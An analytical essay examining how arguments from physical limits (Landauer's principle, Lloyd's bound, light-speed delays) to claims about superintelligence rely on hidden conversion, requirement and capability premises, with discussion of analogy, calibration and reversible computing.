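# Hidden Empirical Premises in Arguments from Physical Limits to AI Capability

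## How an argument from physical limits to AI capability is built

An argument from physical limits to AI capability starts from a physical limit, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and ends with a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) will or will not be able to do. Since the 1950s, physicists have studied how the laws of nature constrain computers. Writers on the future of AI have used their results, mainly to ask whether anyone could build a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly all mental work.

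Arguments from physical limits to AI capability reach contradictory conclusions. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, use the thermodynamics of computation to conclude that a superintelligence on present-day hardware would consume between a thousand and a trillion times the power that all US power stations can generate. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans. The research organisation Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), estimates that computer chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient before they reach a thermodynamic barrier. All three rely on the same physics, including the same maximum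 number of bit erasures per joule, so the disagreement must come from elsewhere in the arguments.

### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second; a human body at rest uses about 100 watts. A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1. Engineers measure the work of AI systems in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and their speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The supercomputer Frontier, the fastest in the world when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, performed about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 million watts, or about 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule.

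The numbers are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a billion is three orders of magnitude larger than a million.

### Three physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a price in heat. Landauer's limit states that a machine at temperature T that erases one bit must release heat of at least

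Q = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule covers at most some 3 × 10^20 erasures. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) writes the limit as a rate: the power a computer uses must be at least kT ln 2 times the number of bits it erases per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd gives the reasoning behind it in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The basic laws of motion never lead two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit of the computer, the machine has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it has become heat.

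The limit applies only to erasing information. The mathematician John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy, but Lloyd notes that he was wrong. A step loses no information if the earlier state can be recovered from the result, and there is no minimum amount of energy that such a step must dissipate. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of these steps, provided the machine may keep a copy of its input. This is called reversible computing. Bennett also answers critics who think Landauer's principle is false or empty. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) lists more critics, including some who dispute the principle for quantum systems entangled with their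 surroundings. Bennett concedes that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, but this hardly weakens arguments about AI that rely on it, since few people dispute the second law.

Lloyd's own bound concerns speed. A physical system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to pass from one state to another that an observer could tell apart from it, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Since a logical operation consists of such changes, a computer with energy E can perform at most

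2E/πħ

operations per second. Lloyd applied this to one kilogram of matter. By Einstein's E = mc², the kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a ceiling of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the energy among more components does not raise the total, because each component then runs proportionally slower. The energy in Lloyd's formula is energy that the machine holds while it works. Landauer's formula counts energy that the machine gives off as heat, and for that reason nobody can simply exchange one figure for the other.

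Lloyd acknowledges that the limit is remote. To reach it, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with an error rate below one in ten billion, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's output. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the limit.

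The speed of light, c, is 3 × 10^8 metres per second, and it limits how soon one part of a computer can respond to another. A signal needs at least 2R/c seconds to cross a machine of radius R, which is about a nanosecond for every 30 centimetres, or a microsecond for a data centre 300 metres across. Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the typical distance between chips grows with the square root of the floor area, so no improvement in cabling can remove the delay from a large enough installation. In Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which is only ten centimetres wide, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so it could do far more work in parallel than in strict sequence.

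Each of these limits is a ceiling that concerns joules, bits, metres or seconds, and none includes a term for proving a theorem or running a company. Roberts, a physicist who works on AI, calculates that about 10^37 servers full of AI chips would collapse under their own gravity into a black hole. He asks whether there is any godlike power that a machine could have with 10^37 chips but would lack with 10^36, and offers no example. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, lists the speed of light and Landauer's principle among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. It adds that such limits "do not easily allow" predictions about concrete abilities, such as curing ageing or simulating a full human brain.

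### The five links

To get from a ceiling on joules and bits to a statement about abilities, an argument has to pass through several premises. Authors often run them together, but it is possible to separate them into a chain of five links:

1. *Law and resource budget.* A law of physics caps what a unit of some resource can do, and the author names an amount of the resource, such as the output of a national grid.
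2. *Conversion premise.* A unit of the resource buys so many useful operations.
3. *Requirement premise.* The task takes so many operations, or so many steps in sequence.
4. *Capability premise.* A system with a given amount of computation will be able to do certain things.
5. *Conclusion.* AI can, or cannot, reach the ability in question.

The law in the first link comes from physics. The size of the budget depends on engineering, economics or choice, and the premises about conversion, requirement and capability come entirely from outside physics.

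Forethought's estimate for chips starts from a law of nature but soon relies on a guess about circuits that nobody has built and a figure for chips now on the market. The law is Landauer's limit, which allows 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. To convert erasures into arithmetic, Forethought assumes that one FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. It presents this figure as a rough estimate, and others might choose a very different one. Dividing by ten gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Existing chips achieve about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

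Even Lloyd's bound, which is already stated in operations, needs a conversion premise. Lloyd's operation is a single change of physical state, and a FLOP involves a great many of them. Living tissue has no agreed unit of operation. In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) estimate that the brain performs anywhere from a few trillion to around 10^19 operations per second, depending on what they count as an operation.

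For the requirement premise, Stiefel and Coggan provide the plainest case. Their equation for the power that a superintelligence would draw is

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power used by a human brain, taken to be 12 watts, f is the factor by which computers are less efficient than brains, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is the margin by which it has to surpass them. If G is eight billion, the result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts. If G is one, it is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times US generating capacity. The equation contains neither Landauer's limit nor any other physical constant. It depends on a premise, stated openly in the paper, that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computations of the same magnitude of complexity in the same time. Anyone who rejects that premise can dismiss the result without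 disputing thermodynamics.

The capability premise is easy to miss because it is often stated in a single clause. Forethought reports its results in orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. It then remarks that if the limits are very high, "ultimate capability levels" could be extreme. No law of physics connects effective compute to capability, though the remark may well be right. Genewein and colleagues show how much the conclusion depends on the relationship between the two. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would multiply it by ten billion over a decade. If abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they also grow ten-billion-fold, but if each further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before, the same decade yields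 ten steps. Genewein and colleagues leave open which of these is nearer the truth. They also observe that simply giving a brute-force search more computation fails in almost every serious domain, including chess, and that the gains have come from searching more cleverly.

Some authors state their premises explicitly. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues against runaway self-improvement by machines and opens with a list of assumptions. These include Landauer's limit, that reversible computing is impractical, and that general intelligence grows more slowly than the computation behind it. Because the assumptions are listed, a reader can easily see that only Landauer's limit, of these three, is textbook physics.

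### Necessary and sufficient budgets

The chain can carry an argument towards "impossible" or towards "possible", and the two directions call for different evidence.

Let N be the smallest number of operations with which any method whatever could do a task. For most tasks of interest nobody knows N, and the best anyone can do is to trap it between two other numbers. A necessary budget is an amount below which no method could do the task, so it is never larger than N. A sufficient budget is an amount that is enough given the right software, so it is never smaller than N. Call the necessary budget L, the sufficient budget U, and the supply of operations S. Then:

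- if S is less than L, the task is impossible on that supply;
- if S is at least U, the task is possible on that supply, given the right software;
- if S lies between L and U, neither conclusion follows.

To show that a capability is impossible, an author must establish a necessary budget and show that it exceeds the supply. Showing that one method needs more than the supply is not enough, because another method may need less. To show that a capability is possible, an author must establish a sufficient budget and show that the supply covers it. Proving that the task needs at least some small amount is not enough, because the true requirement may be far larger. Evidence for a sufficient budget is not evidence for a necessary one, and much confusion in this literature comes from treating a single estimate as both.

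The human brain is the most common example of a system used as both an upper and a lower bound. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* takes the amount of computation in the brain as an upper bound on what a human-level machine requires. This is sound in form, because the brain is an existence proof that this much computation is enough. Stiefel and Coggan use the brain as a lower bound. They grant that a machine need not copy the brain's biological detail, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they rule out in advance that clever programming could reduce that amount. This assumption turns a sufficient amount of computation into a necessary one. They defend it mainly by pointing to the intricacy of real neurons, but intricacy in one working system does not prove that every working system must share it.

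The right conversion rate also depends on whether the argument is for impossibility or possibility. An impossibility argument needs the best rate that any machine could ever achieve, since a sceptic who assumes today's chips has shown only that today's chips fall short. Stiefel and Coggan accept this restriction. They confine their conclusion to current computer architectures and say that they do not consider superintelligence impossible in principle. A possibility argument needs a rate that some machine will actually reach. A physical limit is weak support for such a rate, because physics may permit a rate that no machine ever reaches. Lloyd warns that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". The engineer Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, distinguishes tight limits, which real machines can approach, from loose ones, which are so distant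 that other obstacles stop engineers first. Landauer's limit is still very loose for practical purposes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on that scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

A toy example with round numbers shows how the parts of the argument fit together. Suppose a machine draws 1,000 watts for 1,000 seconds, and so uses a million joules, to work on a design problem that no human team can solve. By Landauer's limit, it can erase at most 3 × 10^26 bits. Suppose also that the best possible machine erases thirty bits per FLOP, using the minimum energy for each, and that engineers can build it. The million joules then supply at most 10^25 FLOP. A sceptic and an optimist agree on all of this but disagree on one point.

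| Link | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Law and budget | 10^6 joules, at most 3 × 10^26 erasures | The same |
| Conversion | 30 erasures per FLOP, hence 10^25 FLOP | The same |
| Requirement | No method can do it in fewer than 10^28 FLOP | A known method does it in 10^22 FLOP |
| Capability | A machine that solves the problem surpasses human designers | The same |
| Conclusion | Impossible on this budget | Possible on this budget |

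The sceptic concludes that the supply is a thousand times smaller than the task requires, and the optimist concludes that it is a thousand times larger. They cannot both be right about the requirement, but facts about heat or energy are not enough to work out who is wrong. That would take studying the design problem and the methods for solving it.

The sceptic's argument is weaker if 10^28 FLOP is what the best existing program needs and nobody has shown that a better one cannot exist. The sceptic can then say that this program will not finish on this budget, which is true and sometimes useful, but not that the task is impossible within the budget. The optimist's argument has a similar limit. If 10^22 FLOP is only an amount that every method must exceed, then a supply a thousand times larger removes one objection but does not show that any method will finish within it.

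### Why people start from physics

Most reasoning about future AI relies on precedents such as the rise of humans over other apes, the Industrial Revolution, and the record of earlier forecasts. A critic can reject each of these by replying that AI is different. But the critic still has to accept thermodynamics, which implies that erasing a bit releases heat in any machine, whatever its design.

Physics also appeals to writers who find the debate about AI too speculative. Roberts worries that nobody can say why an AI system gives one answer and not another, and asks how anyone can then separate science fiction from scientific truth. He answers that AI systems are physical objects and must obey physical limits. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers makes a similar appeal from a more sceptical position. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he offers "the physical reality of computation" as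 the perspective that the debate has lacked, and in a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss superintelligence as if it were a philosophical thought experiment. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue "from first principles" that if computation keeps growing exponentially, heat will constrain AI more than data or capital in the coming decades. The condition that this growth continues is an extrapolation and does not follow from first principles.

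*Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) best shows the appeal of arguing from physical limits, by comparing the promise of superintelligence to that of perpetual motion and calling both silly. A physicist can dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without looking at the drawings because the inventor claims that it delivers more energy than it takes in, which thermodynamics rules out. The promise of superintelligence is about tasks, so someone has to say how much computation those tasks require before thermodynamics applies. A critic who must accept thermodynamics can still dispute that figure.

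The same freedom exists on the optimistic side. A footnote gives the arithmetic behind the claim that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. If a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to match a single spike, it can still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The switching speed is measured, but the thousand operations are an assumption about what thinking requires, and the footnote uses the word "analogy" for the comparison.

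## What makes a premise an analogy

People who argue from physics often do so to avoid relying on analogy, and their critics often reply that the arguments still rely on it. To judge who is right about a given premise, we need to know what an analogy is and what else could support the premise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. The psychologist Dedre Gentner adds that the two things need not look alike. In *Analogy* (2025), she defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold among different elements. For example, electrons were once thought to circle the nucleus as the planets circle the Sun.

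### Five kinds of support

A premise can follow by *deduction from a law*. For example, Landauer's limit implies that a machine at body temperature running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, erases at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, whether it is made of silicon or neurons. Joseph Carlsmith uses this figure in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his research for Open Philanthropy. He warns that it does not by itself cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, since the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP.

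*Direct measurement* supports a premise when someone has measured the thing it is about. Carlsmith's full study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), cites two figures for ResNet-152, an image-recognition program: it uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, and training it took about a billion times as many. These measurements directly support a premise about ResNet-152, but a premise that applies them to the human visual system or to the programs of the next decade needs further support.

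An *existence proof* shows that something is possible by pointing to a case where it happens. Human brains review scientific papers on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow some object to do this. The proof works whether or not the brain resembles a computer, so it does not show that a computer could do the same. Carlsmith fills that gap by assuming that a computer with enough FLOP/s can perform any cognitive task that the brain can. He notes that most scientists share this assumption but some dispute it, and he does not defend it.

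In *extrapolation along a measured trend*, the source and the target are the same series at two dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both forecast when computer hardware would become equivalent to the human brain by extending the growth of computing power into the future. Such a forecast assumes that the causes of past growth will continue to produce it. It also needs an estimate of the hardware level equivalent to a brain, which no trend in hardware can supply.

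The remaining kind of premise is an *analogy*. Stiefel and Coggan needed a figure for how far a superintelligence would have to surpass people, and they started from the common comparison that a superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to the great apes. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one, so they set the figure at three. No law implies this number, and nobody has measured it on a superintelligence. It depends on the assumption that the gap between people and a superintelligence is the same kind of gap as the one between apes and people.

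### What makes an analogy good

Some analogies succeed. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain like morphine, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. But the same form of argument can also fail. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling good analogies from bad ones.

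The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions, rather than a rule, for judging an argument by analogy. The first, which he calls *prior association*, is that the features the two things share must be clearly connected, within the source, to the feature that the argument carries over. The second is that there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, so the two must not differ in any respect on which the connection depends. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. To judge by analogy whether the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, Bartha would check whether each thing used in the proof for rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions, rather than count the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles.

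Stiefel and Coggan's figure of three meets the first condition poorly. For a ratio of brain sizes to stand in for a ratio of abilities, brain size must be closely tied to ability. Yet Carlsmith cites research in which brain size varies as much as twofold among normal humans, and people at the two ends of that range differ in ability far less than people and chimpanzees do. Most of the difference between the species must therefore come from something besides size, which the figure of three does not measure.

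John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks the search for general conditions is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that each good analogy rests on a particular fact about the two things compared, which he calls the fact of analogy, and that its form contributes nothing. Galileo saw points of light on the Moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. Peaks on Earth similarly catch the sun before the plains do, so he concluded that the Moon has mountains. The conclusion was sound because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows the same way in both places. Norton observes that Galileo could just as well have thought of a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

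On this view, we test an analogy by investigating the fact behind it, and the answer may differ from one use to the next. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf compared the model with experiments and found that it predicted well which nuclei are liable to split, but put the energy levels of excited nuclei too far apart. A nucleus is therefore enough like a drop for predicting fission, but not for predicting these energy levels.

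Bartha discusses Norton's theory at length in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020) and elsewhere. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the theory gives little help when nobody knows whether the supporting fact holds, which is usually the case when people resort to analogy. The objection is fair, especially for comparisons between brains and future machines. Under Norton's theory, though, an author who carries a number from one to the other still has to provide a fact that connects them.

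Finding that fact can be hard because of what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Trott describes the problem in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. Researchers study a model, such as a rat, because they cannot study the target directly. To know that a result in rats holds for people, they must know that the two work alike in the relevant respects. But if they knew that much about people, they would have little need to study rats. Steel rejects the assumption that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise, because it makes extrapolation easiest when researchers know least.

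He finds a solution in research on aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but appear not to in mice, and it would be unethical to feed them to people to see which animal is the better guide. Researchers instead compared how each species processes the poison. All three are similar at an early stage, but at a later one mice render the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The poison also caused the same kind of mutation in human cells in a dish as it does in living rats. The researchers only needed to know about the stages in humans at which a difference would have mattered.

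The circle is harder to escape with a superintelligence, because nobody has one to sample. The source, the brain, is also poorly understood. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), notes of Carlsmith's interview with a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computation, describes science as "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works.

### The ox and the car

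Stiefel and Coggan say that the design of a superintelligence doesn't affect the minimum energy it would use. They support this by comparing a car with an ox, which are different but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

Stiefel and Coggan are right about the cart. Work is force multiplied by distance, and the force depends on the cart and the road. Hauling a 500-kilogram cart up a rise of ten metres takes about 49,000 joules, plus whatever friction adds, whether an ox or a car does the hauling. The ox's feed and the car's fuel may contain very different amounts of energy, but Stiefel and Coggan's equation can account for this kind of difference with a separate factor for how wasteful computers are. The comparison also requires a counterpart to the work done on the cart, a quantity that depends only on the task. They use the amount of computation, which they assume is the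 same for a machine as for a brain.

The number of operations, by contrast, depends on the method used. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions. Multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer, 500,500, in two operations. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list of 100,000 may have to check every entry if they start at the top, but at most 17 if they start in the middle and repeatedly discard the half that cannot contain the name. The number of bit erasures also depends on the method, because reversible computing allows the same calculation with many erasures or very few. A task does fix a minimum number of operations, but a brain may use far more.

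The comparison meets Bartha's first condition but not the second. Mechanics explains why the ox and the car do the same work on the cart, so the connection within the source is clear, but computation lacks the feature on which that connection depends.

Physicists once made a similar mistake about heat. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid does, and in the eighteenth century this resemblance led them to conclude that heat, like a fluid, is conserved, meaning that the total never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work can turn into each other, so the comparison with a fluid was useful for understanding how heat spreads but wrong about conservation. Norton uses the case to show that a strong resemblance can mislead people until someone discovers the relevant fact.

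A narrower version of Stiefel and Coggan's claim might still hold. If evolution had found the method that needs the least possible computation for some task, a machine could not do that task with less computation than the brain uses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected this to be nearly true of at least some tasks that also take up most of the brain's resources. That would be the sort of fact Norton asks for. Carlsmith did not investigate whether it is true, and the comparison with the ox gives no reason to think it is.

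### The old bridge

Carlsmith makes his own comparison, in which you want to build a bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You have only one such bridge to learn from. If it is made of bricks, you can count them. If it is made of steel, you first have to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you may become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you will not have learned that you need that many, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

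Only the steel version fits the brain, which does not consist of FLOP, just as a steel bridge does not consist of bricks. Carlsmith adds that it makes little sense to ask how many bricks a steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Someone might mean the fewest bricks that would span the river, or the number needed for a brick bridge of the same shape, and these could be very different. The phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" is ambiguous in the same way.

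Carlsmith's bridge is also an analogy, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The difference between a sufficient budget and a necessary one is a point of logic, which the bridge only makes easier to see. Stiefel and Coggan's cart, by contrast, is their reason for believing that the design of the machine does not matter.

Carlsmith needs a number of FLOP for each signal that passes between neurons. This requires a computer model that reproduces the brain's signals well enough to do the same tasks. He says it does not require the brain to perform anything analogous to a FLOP. The model must match the brain's inputs and outputs, but it may differ in everything else.

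### Calibration or analogy

Carlsmith's rate of exchange is a number taken from one system and applied to another. People disagree about whether using such a number always reintroduces an analogy.

One view is that a premise is an analogy if it applies a figure measured on one kind of system to another. Arguments about AI take estimates of the brain's computation and the efficiency of today's chips and apply them to machines that do not exist yet. This requires assuming that those machines will be like brains or today's chips, and measuring brains or chips more precisely does not support that assumption. On this view, an author who promises to argue from physics without analogy breaks that promise by using even one such figure.

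The other side replies that scientists do this all the time and call it calibration. A structural engineer takes the strength of steel from laboratory samples, not from the beam that will hold up the roof. This reply is helped by a distinction from Daniela Bailer-Jones, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People judge an analogy by how similar the source and target are, but they judge a model by how well it accounts for the data, wherever the idea for it came from. And if every transfer of a number were an analogy, so would be the prediction that a supercomputer will draw the same power tomorrow as today, and calling a premise an analogy would no longer identify a weakness in it.

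A standard tool of engineering fits both descriptions. When hot gas flows through a tube, friction with the wall slows it down, and heat escapes through the wall. The Reynolds analogy states that the two processes work by the same mechanism, which leads to the equation

f/8 = St,

where the friction factor f measures the loss of momentum and the Stanton number St measures the rate of heat transfer. Friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard, so engineers measure the first and calculate the second. As Norton recounts, they did not argue about whether momentum really resembles heat. They tested the equation, and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Within the tested range the Reynolds analogy is a calibrated formula. An engineer who applied it to an untested fluid would be back to relying on resemblance.

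The deciding factor, then, is whether anyone has checked the borrowed number on cases close to the target. Estimates of the brain's computation often count its small parts and assign some number of operations to each. Carlsmith tested this method on a computer chip whose real speed is known. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per clock tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. He cautions that the parts of a chip do not map neatly onto the parts of a brain. Even so, the test could have supported the method and did not, and most borrowed numbers in this field have not been tested even this much.

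The critics are right that borrowing a number from one system and applying it to another always requires a premise that the two are alike, so the argument does not rest on physics alone. But this does not show that the premise is false or even doubtful. The strength of steel in a bridge is also borrowed, from test samples, and people sensibly walk across bridges that depend on it. The objection has force only once the critic says which similarity the premise needs and why it might be missing.

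### A test for borrowed premises

That suggests a premise in an argument about AI is an analogy only if it depends on the source and the target being alike in some respect. If it does, the next step is to identify how they must be alike and look for evidence on whether they are.

The respect in which two things are compared has to be specific. A reply to the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that efficiency is a ratio, so a brain could be as efficient as possible by one measure and very inefficient by another. For example, it might do as much as physics allows per joule but far less than physics allows per second. Even if the brain is close to a physical limit by one measure, machines may therefore have room to do better by another.

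The answer to the question can also differ between premises that start from the same object. Authors might draw these four from the human brain.

| Premise | What must be alike |
|---|---|
| Physics allows some object to do this task on 20 watts. | Nothing |
| A computer running a good enough model of the brain could do this task. | The inputs and outputs of the model and the brain |
| No computer could do this task with less computation than the brain uses. | The cost of the brain's method and of the cheapest method open to any machine |
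| A machine with as much computation as the brain will be as capable as a person. | The quality of the machine's software and of whatever the brain has in its place |

Better neuroscience would help with the second premise by showing how detailed the model has to be, but it could not establish the third, which also concerns methods that no brain has ever used.

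## From joules to operations

Landauer's limit alone cannot supply a conversion premise, because it does not specify how many bits a machine erases per arithmetic operation. Published counts range from zero to several hundred. Depending on the count, today's chips are five to twenty orders of magnitude from the limit.

### Why erasing costs energy and computing need not

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs are random and the machine discards them. Two bits go in, but the output is 0 three times out of four and so carries only about 0.8 of a bit. The machine has lost about 1.2 bits and must release at least about 1.2 times kT ln 2 of heat. If the machine computes the same answer but keeps both inputs and writes the output into blank memory, it loses no information, and the minimum heat is zero.

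D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, apply this bookkeeping to fitting a straight line through data. For a machine that erases its input and saves only its output, the minimum energy is

E = kT ln 2 × (H_in − H_out),

where H_in and H_out are the entropies of the input and output, meaning the average number of bits needed to record each. A machine that fits a line through n points takes in 2n numbers and keeps one, the slope. The minimum therefore grows with the number of points, and the number of multiplications does not enter into it. Using the line afterwards is almost free. To predict y, the machine multiplies x by the slope, and anyone who has the slope can recover x by dividing. Rounding aside, that multiplication erases nothing.

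The formula depends only on the start and end of the computation, so a machine that discards intermediate results dissipates more energy than the formula gives. A machine can also dissipate less by not erasing its input. D'Ambrosia and colleagues note that reversible methods of fitting a line exist, but exclude them by convention.

Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, argues that Landauer's limit applies to memory rather than to computation itself. A digital memory cell is like a ball in one of two valleys, with a hill between them that stops it from crossing by accident. To erase the bit, the machine must move the ball to one chosen valley from whichever valley it is in, which leaves no record of where it started. Tkachenko describes a neural network that works instead like a landscape with a single valley, whose lowest point is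 the answer and shifts as the input changes. If the input changes slowly enough, the ball stays at the bottom and the machine gets back all the work it put in, so the minimum energy for running the network is zero.

Running a network at a useful speed takes about kT of energy for each dimension of its widest layer. For a language model with 65 billion parameters, Tkachenko estimates this at around 10^-14 joules per token (a word or piece of a word). Present hardware uses about one joule per token. Learning, by contrast, takes a few kT to store each parameter, however slowly the machine works.

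Tkachenko tested the theory in simulations of a network with only 1,510 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. The theory does not yet cover attention, which today's language models depend on, and real devices would also spend energy on control and data conversion. The theory is therefore a poor guide to the chips of the next decade, but it shows that von Neumann's guess of kT ln 2 per operation fails for neural networks too.

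### Reversible computing in principle and in practice

In Bennett's method for avoiding erasure, the machine first carries out the calculation and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally, it runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the blank state and leaves only the input and the answer.

Copying into blank memory need not dissipate energy either. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proves this with a register of n zeros. The machine flips each register bit whose matching input bit is 1, which leaves a copy of the input in the register. Repeating the operation restores the zeros. Because the operation is reversible, the machine can perform it while releasing arbitrarily little heat.

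The proof takes the blank register as given. Blank memory is a resource, rather like a charged battery, and a machine that runs indefinitely with finite memory must eventually erase answers it no longer needs. The energy it must dissipate then depends on how many answers it erases, not on how many steps it took to reach them.

Nobody has built a practical reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips. Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, lists some of the reasons in the online thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. A reversible computer needs room to store all the intermediate bits that it may not erase. It also lacks the automatic error correction of ordinary chips, whose gates remove small disturbances by resetting their output to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. In a reversible computer, these disturbances build up until the machine uses energy to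 remove them.

Speed is also an obstacle, because in Tkachenko's formula the energy used is inversely proportional to the time taken. Using a hundredth of the energy therefore means working a hundred times more slowly. A designer could make up for this with a hundred times as many machines, but the extra machines would cost money.

Cannell adds that only one researcher and some graduate students are working on the problem. The researcher is Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratory, whom Carlsmith interviewed for Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020). These are good reasons to doubt that reversible computers will arrive soon, but they are not laws of physics, so anyone who assumes that future machines will erase bits as today's do is making a forecast about engineering.

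### How many erasures make a FLOP

Forethought's figure of 10 erasures per FLOP puts the ceiling about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 FLOP per joule of current chips. Ten is a reasonable guess for a machine that erases little more than its inputs, since two 8-bit numbers contain only 16 bits. Current digital designs erase far more. A standard circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers has 64 cells, one for each pair of digits. Each cell combines its two digits and adds the result to a running total, discarding bits along the way. If a cell erases about eight bits, the multiplication erases about 512. The ceiling is then 6 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, about 4.8 orders of magnitude above current chips. Changing only the assumed circuit therefore reduces the possible improvement from a factor of three million to a factor of 60,000.

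The figure for current chips also rests on an unstated assumption about numerical precision. Nvidia rates its B200 chip, announced in 2024, at about 9 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and half as many on 8-bit numbers, using about 1,000 watts. So 10^13 FLOP per joule is about right for 4-bit arithmetic, but the B200 achieves closer to 5 × 10^12 at 8 bits, the precision assumed in Forethought's figure of ten erasures. With the same precision on both sides, the gaps become 6.8 and 5.1 orders of magnitude.

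Other sources give similar values. Tkachenko estimates that digital accelerators use about 10^7 times the minimum energy, taken as 16 erasures per 16-bit operation, which implies 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a small digit-reading network needs 26,432 multiply-and-add steps and about 5 × 10^12 kT of energy. At two FLOP per step, that comes to 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

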